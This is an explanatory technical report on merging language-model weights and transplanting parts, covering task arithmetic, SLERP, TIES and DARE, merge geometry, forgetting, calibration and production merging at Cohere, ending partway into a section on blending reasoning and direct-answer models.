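# How merging model weights and replacing output heads affect reasoning and safety

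## How model weights are merged and parts exchanged

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them to text. Training sets the weights, but it is slow and expensive. Developers can also make a new model without further training by working directly on the weights of existing ones. In merging, they compute every weight of the new model from the corresponding weights of two or more parent models. In transplanting, they copy selected parts of one model into another and leave the rest unchanged. Both methods start from checkpoints, which are saved copies of all a model's weights at one point in its training.

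### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The first part of a transformer, the input embeddings, is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen3 family has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A token's row becomes its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the network.

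The hidden state then passes through a stack of blocks, 28 of them in the smallest Qwen3 model and 94 in the largest. Each block contains an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which works on each token's hidden state separately. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, give the two computations in a simplified form that comes to this:

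attention(x) = O [ softmax( (Qx)(Kx)ᵀ / √d ) (Vx) ]

MLP(x) = D [ σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux) ]

Here x is the hidden state and each capital letter is a weight matrix. Q and K produce lists of length d whose dot products measure how relevant one token is to another. The softmax turns these scores into proportions that add up to one, which are used to blend the content that V supplies. O, the output projection, maps the blend back to the hidden state's format. In the MLP, G and U map the hidden state to longer lists, σ is a simple nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and D maps the result back to the original length. The block adds each result to the hidden state.

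Normalisation layers keep the hidden state's values in range by rescaling it to a standard size, then multiply each entry by a learned weight. In Qwen3, as in most recent models, one comes before each attention part, one before each MLP, and one after the final block.

The output head, usually labeled lm_head in model files, is a matrix at the end of the model that turns the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The output head is different from the output projection, o_proj, which occurs in every block.

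Some models use the same matrix for their input embeddings and output head. The three smallest Qwen3 models, up to 4 billion weights, do this, while those from 8 billion upwards keep two separate matrices. Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT also shares the matrix, so anyone who wants to replace only the embeddings or only the head must first split it into two copies. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) reports that accuracy on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of physical common sense, fell by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points when new input embeddings also served as the output head.

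### Stages of training, and why people avoid them

Training comes in stages, and merges usually combine models that differ in the later ones. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests with good answers, and often on pairs of better and worse answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. Safety training uses much the same methods to make the model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Reasoning training teaches it to write out long reasoning before answering, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

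These stages branch in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Think version that reasons at length and an Instruct version that answers directly, both built from one pretrained model. The run that led to the first 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days. At $2 per processor-hour, the whole run comes to $2.75 million. Merging, by contrast, needs only element-by-element arithmetic on existing files, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than one parent. Partway through training, Olmo's developers ran one stage twice in parallel and merged the two results.

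Saving money is one motive. Another is to combine skills, for example those of a mathematics model and a programming model. Organisations also accumulate dozens of fine-tuned checkpoints for particular jobs, as Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, point out, and merging offers a use for them. (Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of data.)

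Owners of reasoning models often want shorter answers. Shao and Wu found that a small mathematics model averaged 2,421 tokens per answer on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, while a reasoning model fine-tuned from it averaged 11,892. Merging the two kinds of model might shorten the reasoning model's answers while keeping much of its accuracy.

People also use transplants to recover what an update has damaged. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini sometimes did worse at mathematics than the older Phi-3-mini. With answers capped at 128 tokens, copying 64 matrices from the old model into the new one raised the new model's score from 8 to 13 correct out of 50. This was the best of five settings on a very small test, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as an estimate of the effect's size.

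### Averages and task vectors

The simplest merge is linear interpolation. Write A and B for the complete lists of weights of two parents. The merged model M is

M = (1 − λ)A + λB

where λ, the mixing weight, is here the share of parent B. At λ = 0 the result is A, at λ = 1 it is B, and at λ = 0.5 it is the plain average. A model with only three weights is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that developers fine-tuned both parents from the same starting model S:

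| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model S | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Parent A | 1.4 | 2.6 | −0.9 |
| Parent B | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Change A − S | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Change B − S | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

With λ = 0.25, the first merged weight is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.35. The same calculation gives 2.35 and −0.725 for the other two weights. The plain average is (1.3, 2.1, −0.55).

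Any number of parent models can be averaged. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different training settings and averaged the weights of the resulting models. The average of all 72 classified 79.97% of ImageNet pictures correctly, slightly below the best single model at 80.38%. They also built a "greedy" average by adding models in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if it did not lower the score on held-out pictures. This average reached 81.03%.

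Task arithmetic works on the changes in the last two rows of the table. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named such a difference a task vector: the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of its starting model. To merge, one adds the task vectors to the starting model:

M = S + λ[(A − S) + (B − S)]

In this formula λ scales the changes from both parents together. The two task vectors in the table sum to (0.6, 0.2, 0.9), so λ = 1 gives (1.6, 2.2, −0.1). The first weight is now larger than in either parent, because it increased in both parents and the sum includes both increases. Interpolation with λ between 0 and 1 cannot make a weight larger than it is in both parents. With λ = 0.5 the result is (1.3, 2.1, −0.55), the same as the plain average of the parents. In practice people try several values of λ and keep the one that scores best on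 held-out data.

Subtracting a task vector, rather than adding it, pushes the model away from whatever B learned. Here, S − (B − S) is (0.8, 2.4, −1.8). Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

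### SLERP, TIES and DARE

Three refinements appear throughout the merging literature. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, comes from computer animation and addresses a geometrical side effect of averaging. If one thinks of each parent as an arrow from zero, the midpoint of two arrows that point in different directions is shorter than the arrows themselves: for two of equal length at right angles, it has 71% of their length. SLERP moves along an arc instead of the straight line:

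M = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] A + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] B

where Ω is the angle between A and B, and λ again counts parent B. Between parents of equal length, the length stays constant all the way. The method takes two parents at a time, and according to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, people mostly apply it layer by layer.

SLERP's correction is small when the parent models are closely related. Parents A and B in the table are about 14 degrees apart, and their SLERP midpoint, (1.31, 2.12, −0.55), differs from the plain average by less than 1%. The one direct comparison in *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) also found little difference. A merge of a medical model and a chat model, both from the same Llama 2 starting model, scored 39.1% on medical licensing questions with linear interpolation and 39.2% with SLERP.

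TIES addresses a different problem, visible in the second column of the table. Parent A raised that weight by 0.6 and parent B lowered it by 0.4, so adding the changes leaves 0.2 and serves neither parent well. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the others to zero. Their standard recipe keeps the top 20%. Keeping two out of three in the example leaves (0.4, 0.6, 0) for A and (0, −0.4, 0.8) for B.
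2. Elect signs: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. Here all three are positive. Size counts in this election, so one large change can outweigh several small ones in the other direction.
3. Average: for each weight, take the mean of only those non-zero changes that have the elected sign. The result is (0.4, 0.6, 0.8).

Adding this to the starting model with λ = 1, the value in the standard recipe, gives (1.4, 2.6, −0.2). The merge resolves the conflict over the second weight by entirely discarding parent B's decrease.

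Published results labeled TIES are not always comparable. Hitit and colleagues kept the largest 10% of changes and set λ to 0.1. In the last step, their formula also divides by the total number of parents, while Yadav and colleagues divide by the number that agree. In the example, that difference alone would halve every change.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins out a task vector at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change to zero with probability p and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, parent A's first change of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8, with equal chances, so on average it is still 0.4. A linear layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so its average output stays the same too:

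(1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) × change = change

The equality holds on average over many random draws in one linear layer. A real merge uses a single draw in a deep network with nonlinear steps, and the paper describes its argument as rough. The experiments are stronger evidence. It was often possible to delete 90% of the changes from fine-tuning, and sometimes 99% in large models, with little loss of performance. Without the rescaling, performance fell noticeably once 30% or 40% of the changes were deleted.

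DARE worked after ordinary fine-tuning, which changed most weights by less than 0.002, but failed after long continued pretraining, which changed them by around 0.03. DARE only prepares task vectors, so it needs a second method to combine them, hence labels such as "DARE-TIES".

### Copying parts whole

A transplant copies a matrix from a source model into a target model without blending the two. Under Yoon and colleagues' definition, the two matrices must have the same name and shape. The copy replaces the entire old matrix, along with any bias terms. For example, copying parent B's third weight into parent A gives (1.4, 2.6, −0.2).

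That matches the TIES result above, but the methods differ. TIES settles each weight separately, while a transplant moves a whole matrix of perhaps millions of weights at once. The weights within the matrix therefore still fit one another, and any misfit arises where the matrix receives a hidden state produced by the other model's layers. One can also describe a transplant as an extreme merge in which λ is 1 for some matrices and 0 for the rest. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) treats transplants and merges this way when it combines a safety-tuned model with a multilingual one. For each attention or MLP part, the method either picks one parent's task vector or interpolates between the two.

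The exchanged parts vary in size. Shao and Wu copied a single kind of matrix, such as the output projection, in every block. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) replaces a continuous run of whole layers, putting the middle layers of a model trained to reason in English into one trained to reason in another language. Hobbyists have also stacked layers from several models into a deeper one, which they call "frankenmerging". Goliath-120b is a well-known example.

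These studies rarely examine output heads. Yoon and colleagues excluded them from the start, along with embeddings and normalisation layers, as parts that do not transfer. There is therefore much less evidence on replacing heads than on merging weights, and most of the evidence on heads is indirect.

### Tools and requirements

Most people who merge language models use mergekit, an open-source program from Arcee. The user writes a short text file that specifies the parent models, the method and the mixing weight, which may vary by layer or between attention and MLP blocks. The program matches matrices by name and loads only those it needs at each step, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor.

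Mergekit's layer-copying mode handles only the transformer layers and leaves out the token embeddings and the output head, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), a tool built on the same interface. It is therefore worth checking which parent's head ended up in a model assembled this way.

Every method here depends on matching architectures. A merge combines all the corresponding weights of the parent models, so the parents must have the same number of layers, the same hidden state length and the same values for anything else that determines the shape of a matrix. A transplant needs a match only for the parts it moves. When shapes differ, researchers can sometimes fit a conversion between two models instead of just copying weights. *Are All Models Multimodal?* did this to bring embeddings from other model families into Gemma.

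Two models' weights can be combined arithmetically if their shapes match, but matching shapes don't guarantee a good result. Song and Zheng treat a shared starting model as the most important condition for that, because the weights of fine-tuned copies of one model usually stay close enough together for their average to work. When two models are trained separately from scratch, the same position in a matrix can serve unrelated purposes in each, even if their shapes are identical, and a plain average of them typically fails.

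## General ability, forgetting and calibration after a merge

An average of two fine-tuned copies of one model usually doesn't perform worse than both copies, at least on general tests. Averaging two networks could easily have that result, because the effect of each weight depends on many others. The geometry of training explains why fine-tuned copies usually avoid this and helps predict which merges will fail.

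### Why an average of two networks can work

Training reduces a model's loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives little probability to the tokens that come next in a text. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so the losses can be pictured as a landscape in which each location is a complete set of weights and the height is the loss. Linear interpolation picks a point on the straight line between the weights of two parent models, and the merge works if the loss at that point is low.

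Song and Zheng define the standard terms. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss along the straight line between their weights is at most slightly above the worse model's loss. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the worse model's loss. If the models have losses of 1.8 and 2.0, and the loss peaks at 2.1 between them, the barrier is 0.1. Networks trained separately from scratch often have a high barrier between them, even when a curved path of low loss connects them. Fine-tuned copies of one model usually have little or no barrier between them, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the copies stay in the same low-loss region, or basin, as the original model.

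A short calculation shows why distance matters. Take parent A and measure the loss on the task A learned, written L_A. Training left A near a low point, where the slope is about zero, so the loss of a nearby model M depends mainly on curvature:

L_A(M) ≈ L_A(A) + ½ (M − A)ᵀ H (M − A)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at A, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If λ is parent B's share of the merge, then M − A = λ(B − A). Write D for the distance between the parents and h for the curvature along the line from A to B. The formula becomes

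L_A(M) − L_A(A) ≈ ½ λ² h D²

At the midpoint, where λ = 0.5, the increase for parent A's task is hD²/8. It is proportional to the curvature h and to the square of the distance D between the parents. At λ = 0.1, the increase is only one twenty-fifth as large as at the midpoint. The same formula holds for parent B's task with 1 − λ in place of λ, so a smaller λ reduces the increase for A's task but raises it for B's.

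When both parents learned the same task, the average can be better than either. If the loss has the shape of a bowl and the parents lie on opposite sides of the bottom, the midpoint is lower than both. That picture fits the averaged CLIP models described earlier, the best of which beat every single model. A merge of this kind fails when there is a ridge between the parents. Song and Zheng give an upper limit on the damage:

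L(M) − ½ [L(A) + L(B)] ≤ (K/8) D²

where K is the greatest curvature, upward or downward, that the loss can have. This limit also grows with the squared distance. Neither formula predicts the score of a real merge, since K is hard to know for a model with billions of weights and the approximation above holds only near parent A. They do explain why developers should worry about parents that have moved far apart.

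### Parents with different ancestors

Models trained separately from scratch have a further problem, which a small network can illustrate. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. The first unit outputs x₁ when x₁ is positive and zero otherwise, and the second does the same with x₂. The network's output is the first unit's value minus the second's. Another network has the same units in the opposite order, with its output weights swapped to match. The two networks give identical outputs for every input.

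Averaging the two networks' weights produces a network that outputs zero for every input. Each of its hidden units receives half of x₁ plus half of x₂, so the unit's value depends only on their sum. The output weights are +1 and −1 in one original network and −1 and +1 in the other, so they average to zero.

The n hidden units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways, or about 3.6 million for ten units, and training from scratch produces one of these orders more or less arbitrarily. Before averaging two networks, researchers can search for the reordering that best matches one network's units to the other's. Song and Zheng explain that the values inside the merged network may still have the wrong distribution, and that rescaling them reduces the barrier further. Fine-tuned copies of one model avoid these problems because each unit keeps its place and roughly its role from the starting model.

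### What happens to general ability

Many merging experiments combine models trained for clearly different tasks. Hitit and colleagues instead used fine-tunes that people had uploaded to Hugging Face, the main public site for model files. They took twelve fine-tunes of each of four starting models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Qwen3. The fine-tunes of the smallest Llama model include a smart-home assistant, an evaluator of business offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*, and a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests.

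For each starting model, they drew fifteen random groups of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, merged every group with each method, and also merged all twelve. They then ran sixteen standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions on common sense, science, medicine and general knowledge.

The fine-tunes themselves did poorly. Only a quarter of them scored higher than their starting model, and on average they scored 1.1 percentage points lower. Merging them often more than reversed that loss, depending on the method. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points:

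| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |

Model Stock moves from the starting model towards the average of the fine-tunes, but less far when the fine-tunes differ more from each other. The last three methods break each matrix of changes into separate directions, each with a strength. TSV-Merge keeps each fine-tune's strongest directions and removes the overlap between them. Iso-C gives all directions of the combined change the same strength. Subspace Boosting strengthens only the weak ones and is added to another merging method.

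Task arithmetic was the only merging method to give steady gains of any size. With six or more parents, every task arithmetic merge that Hitit and colleagues sampled beat its starting model, though generally by less than one point. TIES and Model Stock stayed close to the starting model's score. TSV-Merge and Iso-C made the model worse, and more so as the number of parents increased. Averages can hide large changes on single tests. One Iso-C merge produced the largest gain on any benchmark, 13% on a test of physical reasoning, even though its average score fell by 2.5 points.

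The "task arithmetic" that succeeded here was a plain average of the fine-tuned models, as in the earlier example with two parents, because Hitit and colleagues set λ to 1 and used a mergekit setting that divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of parents.

Averaging is safe because the task vectors partly cancel, which leaves a smaller change to the weights. The task vectors in this collection were nearly at right angles to one another, so the fine-tunes had changed the weights in mostly unrelated directions. The average of n such vectors of equal length has only 1/√n of that length. For twelve parents that is 29%, and by the squared-distance rule the merge should do about a twelfth as much damage to the starting model's abilities as a single fine-tune. Hitit and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed as λ went from 0.1 to 1.9, and dropped only at λ = 10. When they stopped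 dividing by n, accuracy fell quickly as λ increased.

They suggest that TIES lost this protection. After its trimming and sign election, the remaining changes add up instead of cancelling. Its accuracy fell steadily as λ rose, so they used λ = 0.1 in the main comparison, which almost guarantees a result close to the starting model. The two methods that did worst had moved the weights much farther, often by 100 to 300, compared with less than 50 for the others.

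These gains are real but modest, and one comparison exaggerates them. For three of the four starting models, the twelve-model average beat the fine-tune that Hitit and colleagues treated as the best by 0.8 to 1.7 points. But for both Qwen3 models, that fine-tune scored 0.7 or 0.8 points below the starting model, so it was a weak baseline. It may not have been the best fine-tune either, since the same study reports that some Qwen3 fine-tunes scored above their starting models. For Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tune was unusually strong. No average of four or more parents matched it, and the average of all twelve scored 0.6 points lower. The benchmarks also do little to show whether a merged model can write a long, coherent answer.

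Merging caused fewer problems when the parent models had been fine-tuned for well-defined tasks. In a separate test with Qwen3 models, Hitit and colleagues merged three medical and three mathematics fine-tunes. On each subject, merging all six with the simpler methods worked about as well as merging only the three fine-tuned for that subject.

### Losses in specialised skills

A developer who merges a mathematics model with another specialist mostly cares whether the merged model keeps their specialist skills. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives results for five specialised fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B and for pairs of them merged by task arithmetic. One of the five scored far higher than the others on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 83.5% correct. Another did best on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a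 minimum length. It followed them 54.5% of the time.

The merge of these two models kept almost all of the mathematical ability, scoring 81.9%, but it scored only 26.8% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. That was less than half the better parent's score. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 49.7%, close to that parent's 50.1%. Testing only MMLU and mathematics would have missed the loss in instruction following.

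Another pair of models scored 37.8% and 27.1% on GSM8K, but their merge unexpectedly scored 53.9%. On IFEval, the merge scored 36.8%, below the better parent's 54.5%. A merge can therefore improve one skill beyond both parents while damaging another, though these results cover only one model size and one merging method.

### Interpolating back to recover lost skills

Instruction and preference training can make a model lose some of its general ability, which researchers call the "alignment tax". An early remedy was to interpolate between the model's weights from before and after this training. In 2024, Lin and colleagues compared several remedies and found that this averaging gave the best trade-off between keeping old skills and following human preferences. The method is attractive because it needs neither the original training data nor any more training.

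Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions instead of comparing average scores. They counted a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before a change and wrongly after it, and as a gain if the reverse happened. From both counts, they subtracted the number of switches that guessing alone would produce.

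For example, suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and a later version answers 70. The drop of 10 could conceal 15 forgotten questions and 5 new correct answers. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, guessing accounts for

(1 − 0.80)/(4 − 1) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.02

of the questions in each direction. The corrected figures are then 13% forgotten and 3% gained. By this measure, ordinary instruction tuning made Qwen2.5 models forget between 6.7% and 8.5% of questions overall, with larger losses on cultural topics.

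Harmon and colleagues then tried to reverse forgetting by merging three later models with the checkpoints they came from. Two of them, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, were reasoning models trained from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The third, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had undergone long continued pretraining on code. The table shows their results for linear interpolation, measured as accuracy after subtracting lucky guesses. The first two rows cover MMLU questions and the last covers a wider set. Weight drift is the length of the task vector as a percentage of the length of the earlier model's weight vector.

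| Later model | Weight drift | Earlier model | Later model alone | Merge, 20% earlier | Merge, 80% earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker | 1.8% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 62.6% | 67.3% |
| OpenThinker3 | 20% | 64–68% | 64–67% | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 87% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 53.9% |

OpenThinker is the one clear success. Its reasoning training had lowered its score on these questions by about six points, and a merge weighted 80% towards the earlier model recovered them all and added another point. However, the comparison leaves out competition mathematics, where OpenThinker had improved most. Harmon and colleagues warn that moving further towards the earlier model gradually erases the reasoning gains. The next section covers how such merges trade accuracy against length of reasoning.

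The OpenThinker3 merges repeated words, phrases or strings of numbers, often without reaching an answer. Both parents answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, but the merges answered less than a third correctly, even when the earlier model made up 80% of the merge. This looks like a high barrier between two good models, despite their shared ancestor.

Qwen2.5-Coder is harder to classify. Harmon and colleagues call it a failure, and both linear merges did worse than either parent in logic, but the one with 20% of the earlier model scored between its parents overall. SLERP did considerably worse than linear merging, with overall scores of 49.9% and 46.1%. The two methods give nearly the same result when the parents are closely related, but not when they are this far apart.

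Harmon and colleagues attribute the failures to weight drift. OpenThinker3 had moved about eleven times as far from its starting model as OpenThinker had, so if the curvature were the same, the squared-distance rule would predict over a hundred times as much damage. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Qwen2.5-Coder had drifted more than four times as far as OpenThinker3 and its merges were damaged much less. The tests were different, and OpenThinker3 had more opportunity to fall into a loop because it had to write out its reasoning. Still, curvature may matter as much as distance. There are too few models here to establish how much drift is safe.

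The older and newer claims are therefore compatible. Interpolation can restore lost skills when later training changed the weights only slightly, but it may destroy a model whose weights changed a lot. Weight drift is easy to calculate before merging, and a large value is a good reason for caution.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

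ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with an average confidence of 90% and gets 42 (70%) right. It answers another 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 22 (55%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Zero is ideal, but a model with a low ECE can still often be wrong. For example, a model that always reports 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time has an ECE of zero.

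Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning makes them overconfident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested whether blending a model's pretrained and instruction-tuned versions helps. They tried nine mixing weights on Google's Gemma-3 family, Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. In the table, λ is the instruction-tuned model's share and the method is SLERP. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and MATH Level 5 is the hardest level of a set of school competition problems.

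| Model | λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| | 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| | 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| | 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 43.6% | 0.063 | 29.4% | 22.6% |
| | 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.148 | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| | 0.9 | 45.0% | 0.277 | 56.8% | 35.8% |
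| | 1 | 43.1% | 0.451 | 71.4% | 49.0% |

The instruction-tuned Gemma model was right 39.8% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.533. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%. Merging at λ = 0.5 halved the ECE and raised accuracy above that of both parents. The Qwen model also gained accuracy, and its ECE fell by two thirds. Both merged models were still much less well calibrated than their pretrained versions.

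Larger models benefited more from blending. The best blend beat the instruction-tuned parent on MMLU-Pro by over four points for the Gemma models with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, but by less than one point for the 4-billion-parameter model. The blends also gave more varied answers to open-ended prompts. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts how answers are distributed in a human population, the best blend scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one.

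Hu and colleagues conclude that some blends are at least as accurate as the instruction-tuned parent and better calibrated. That holds for the multiple-choice tests, but the last two columns of the table show losses on other tasks. At λ = 0.5, the Gemma model's IFEval score fell by nearly 30 points and its score on difficult mathematics by 13. This blend follows instructions less than half the time, so it is not a good general assistant even if it is well calibrated.

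A smaller step back is a better compromise for some models. At λ = 0.9, Gemma-3-12B lost about one point on each of the two demanding tests, while its ECE on MMLU-Pro still fell from 0.533 to 0.430. At the same setting, Qwen2.5-7B lost 13 points in mathematics and 15 on IFEval. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell from 0.191 to 0.064 with no change in MMLU-Pro accuracy, but its IFEval score dropped from 73.0% to 39.2%. No single mixing weight works well for all three families. Safety can also worsen. Gemma-3-12B's safety score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell from 86.4 to 58.2 at λ = 0.9.

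The choice of merging method made little difference to multiple-choice accuracy, but it sometimes changed written answers a great deal. At λ = 0.8, SLERP and linear blends of Qwen2.5-7B scored within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. On IFEval, the SLERP blend scored 58.0% and the linear one 36.4%. The cause is unclear. The linear blends' IFEval scores rose and fell sharply as λ changed, so one blend's score is a poor guide to the scores of blends with similar λ values.

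Scaling the task vector beyond the instruction-tuned model (λ above 1) was always harmful. When Hu and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-12B, most scores dropped slightly at λ = 1.1. At λ = 2, IFEval fell to 10.3%, MATH Level 5 to 0.6%, and MMLU-Pro to 11.6%, little better than guessing among ten options. Calibration also got worse.

They explain the improvement between 0 and 1 geometrically. Instruction tuning may push the model into a narrow, sharply curved part of the basin, where its predictions become extreme, and interpolation moves it back towards a flatter region. They present this as an interpretation and offer no formal theory of why a merged model can be more accurate than both of the original models.

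Temperature scaling is a simpler way to correct confidence. It divides all the logits by one number before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. It does not change which answer comes first, so it cannot raise accuracy, and choosing the number requires some labelled examples. Hu and colleagues see these as reasons to prefer merging. But if overconfidence is the only problem, keeping the top answer unchanged is an advantage, because the model loses none of its skill in mathematics.

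### Merging in released models

Some developers routinely merge models as part of production. As described earlier, the Olmo 3 team averaged two parallel runs of one training stage. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, used merging much more extensively for a model with 111 billion weights. Its technical report, *Command A* (2025), is unusually frank about the difficulties.

Separate teams at Cohere trained expert models for areas such as code, mathematics, safety, tool use and long documents. They merged these experts after supervised training, then used preference data to train a new set of experts from the merged model, and merged those too. This let each team work on its own schedule and choose its own training settings. Cohere could also shift the balance between skills by changing a few mixing weights, without retraining.

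Cohere merged its experts by plain weighted averaging and found the mixing weights by trial. SLERP and task vectors gave no significant improvement. This agrees with the in-the-wild results, even though its experts were far better matched than a random collection of public models.

Giving an expert more weight usually improved the merged model in that expert's area, but the losses in other areas were "much less predictable", according to the report. Because the weights must add up to one, increasing one expert's weight reduces the total left for the others. Staff therefore combined informed guesses with a brute-force search around the current best mixture.

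Cohere also found "collisions", in which one expert damages the skills of others. It detected them by leaving out one expert at a time and checking whether the merge improved. Some collisions came only from small differences in style or formatting in the data that several experts shared. As a remedy, Cohere gave every expert a little data from the other areas. Using the models with the highest reasoning scores sometimes made the combined model worse. Cohere got better results by first testing how each reasoning candidate merged with an instruction-following model, and choosing on that basis.

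Cohere's experts were particularly weak on long documents, because they usually trained on short texts and lost some of their ability to handle long ones. Merging an expert back with its starting model recovered a significant part of that ability while keeping the new skill. Harmon and colleagues got mixed results from the same interpolation, but Cohere could choose and retrain its experts until they merged well. Cohere still found it easier to preserve the ability by starting every expert from a model that could already handle long texts.

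Using a common starting model also solved a problem with special tokens. Some experts used tokens, for example to mark a call to an outside tool, that other experts had not been trained on. Taking the embeddings of those tokens only from the experts trained on them helped somewhat. Starting all experts from a model already trained on the tokens, and then merging the embeddings like any other weights, worked much better.

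Cohere also merged at a smaller scale. Staff trained the code expert repeatedly with different random seeds and averaged the best two or three models, which gave a better starting point for further training. The multilingual team saw a slight benefit from this method after supervised training but none after preference tuning. After reinforcement learning on code, staff merged the resulting model with the checkpoint it started from.

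After merging, Cohere put Command A through a stage called polishing, with more supervised training, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, partly to repair faults that the merges had introduced. According to Cohere's report, this stage did more than any other to make the model respond safely and helpfully. Command A's published scores, such as 90.9% on IFEval, therefore describe a merged model after substantial further training. They can't be used to predict how well two downloaded models will perform when merged with mergekit and not trained further.

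Averaging the weights took little computation. Testing was the bottleneck, because Cohere tracked 500 measures and had to run each candidate merge to see what it had lost.

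## Blending a direct-answer model with a reasoning model

In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-4B in two versions, much like those of Olmo 3. The Instruct model answers directly, while the Thinking model first writes out long reasoning that ends with a closing tag. Blending the two takes little compute and is a way to look for a model in between. In this section, λ is the reasoning model's share of the blend.

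### Long-to-short merging

Blending a direct-answer model with a reasoning model is usually called long-to-short merging. An early example is Kimi k1.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI described in January 2025. Its developers averaged the weights of a model that reasons at length and one that reasons briefly. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Kimi team got more efficient models by fine-tuning with a penalty on long answers. Another group found it hard to shorten the answers of models with 14 and 32 billion weights without harming their reasoning.

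Asking for short answers in the prompt is simpler than merging models, but according to *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), such instructions typically fail to control length consistently when tasks vary in difficulty.

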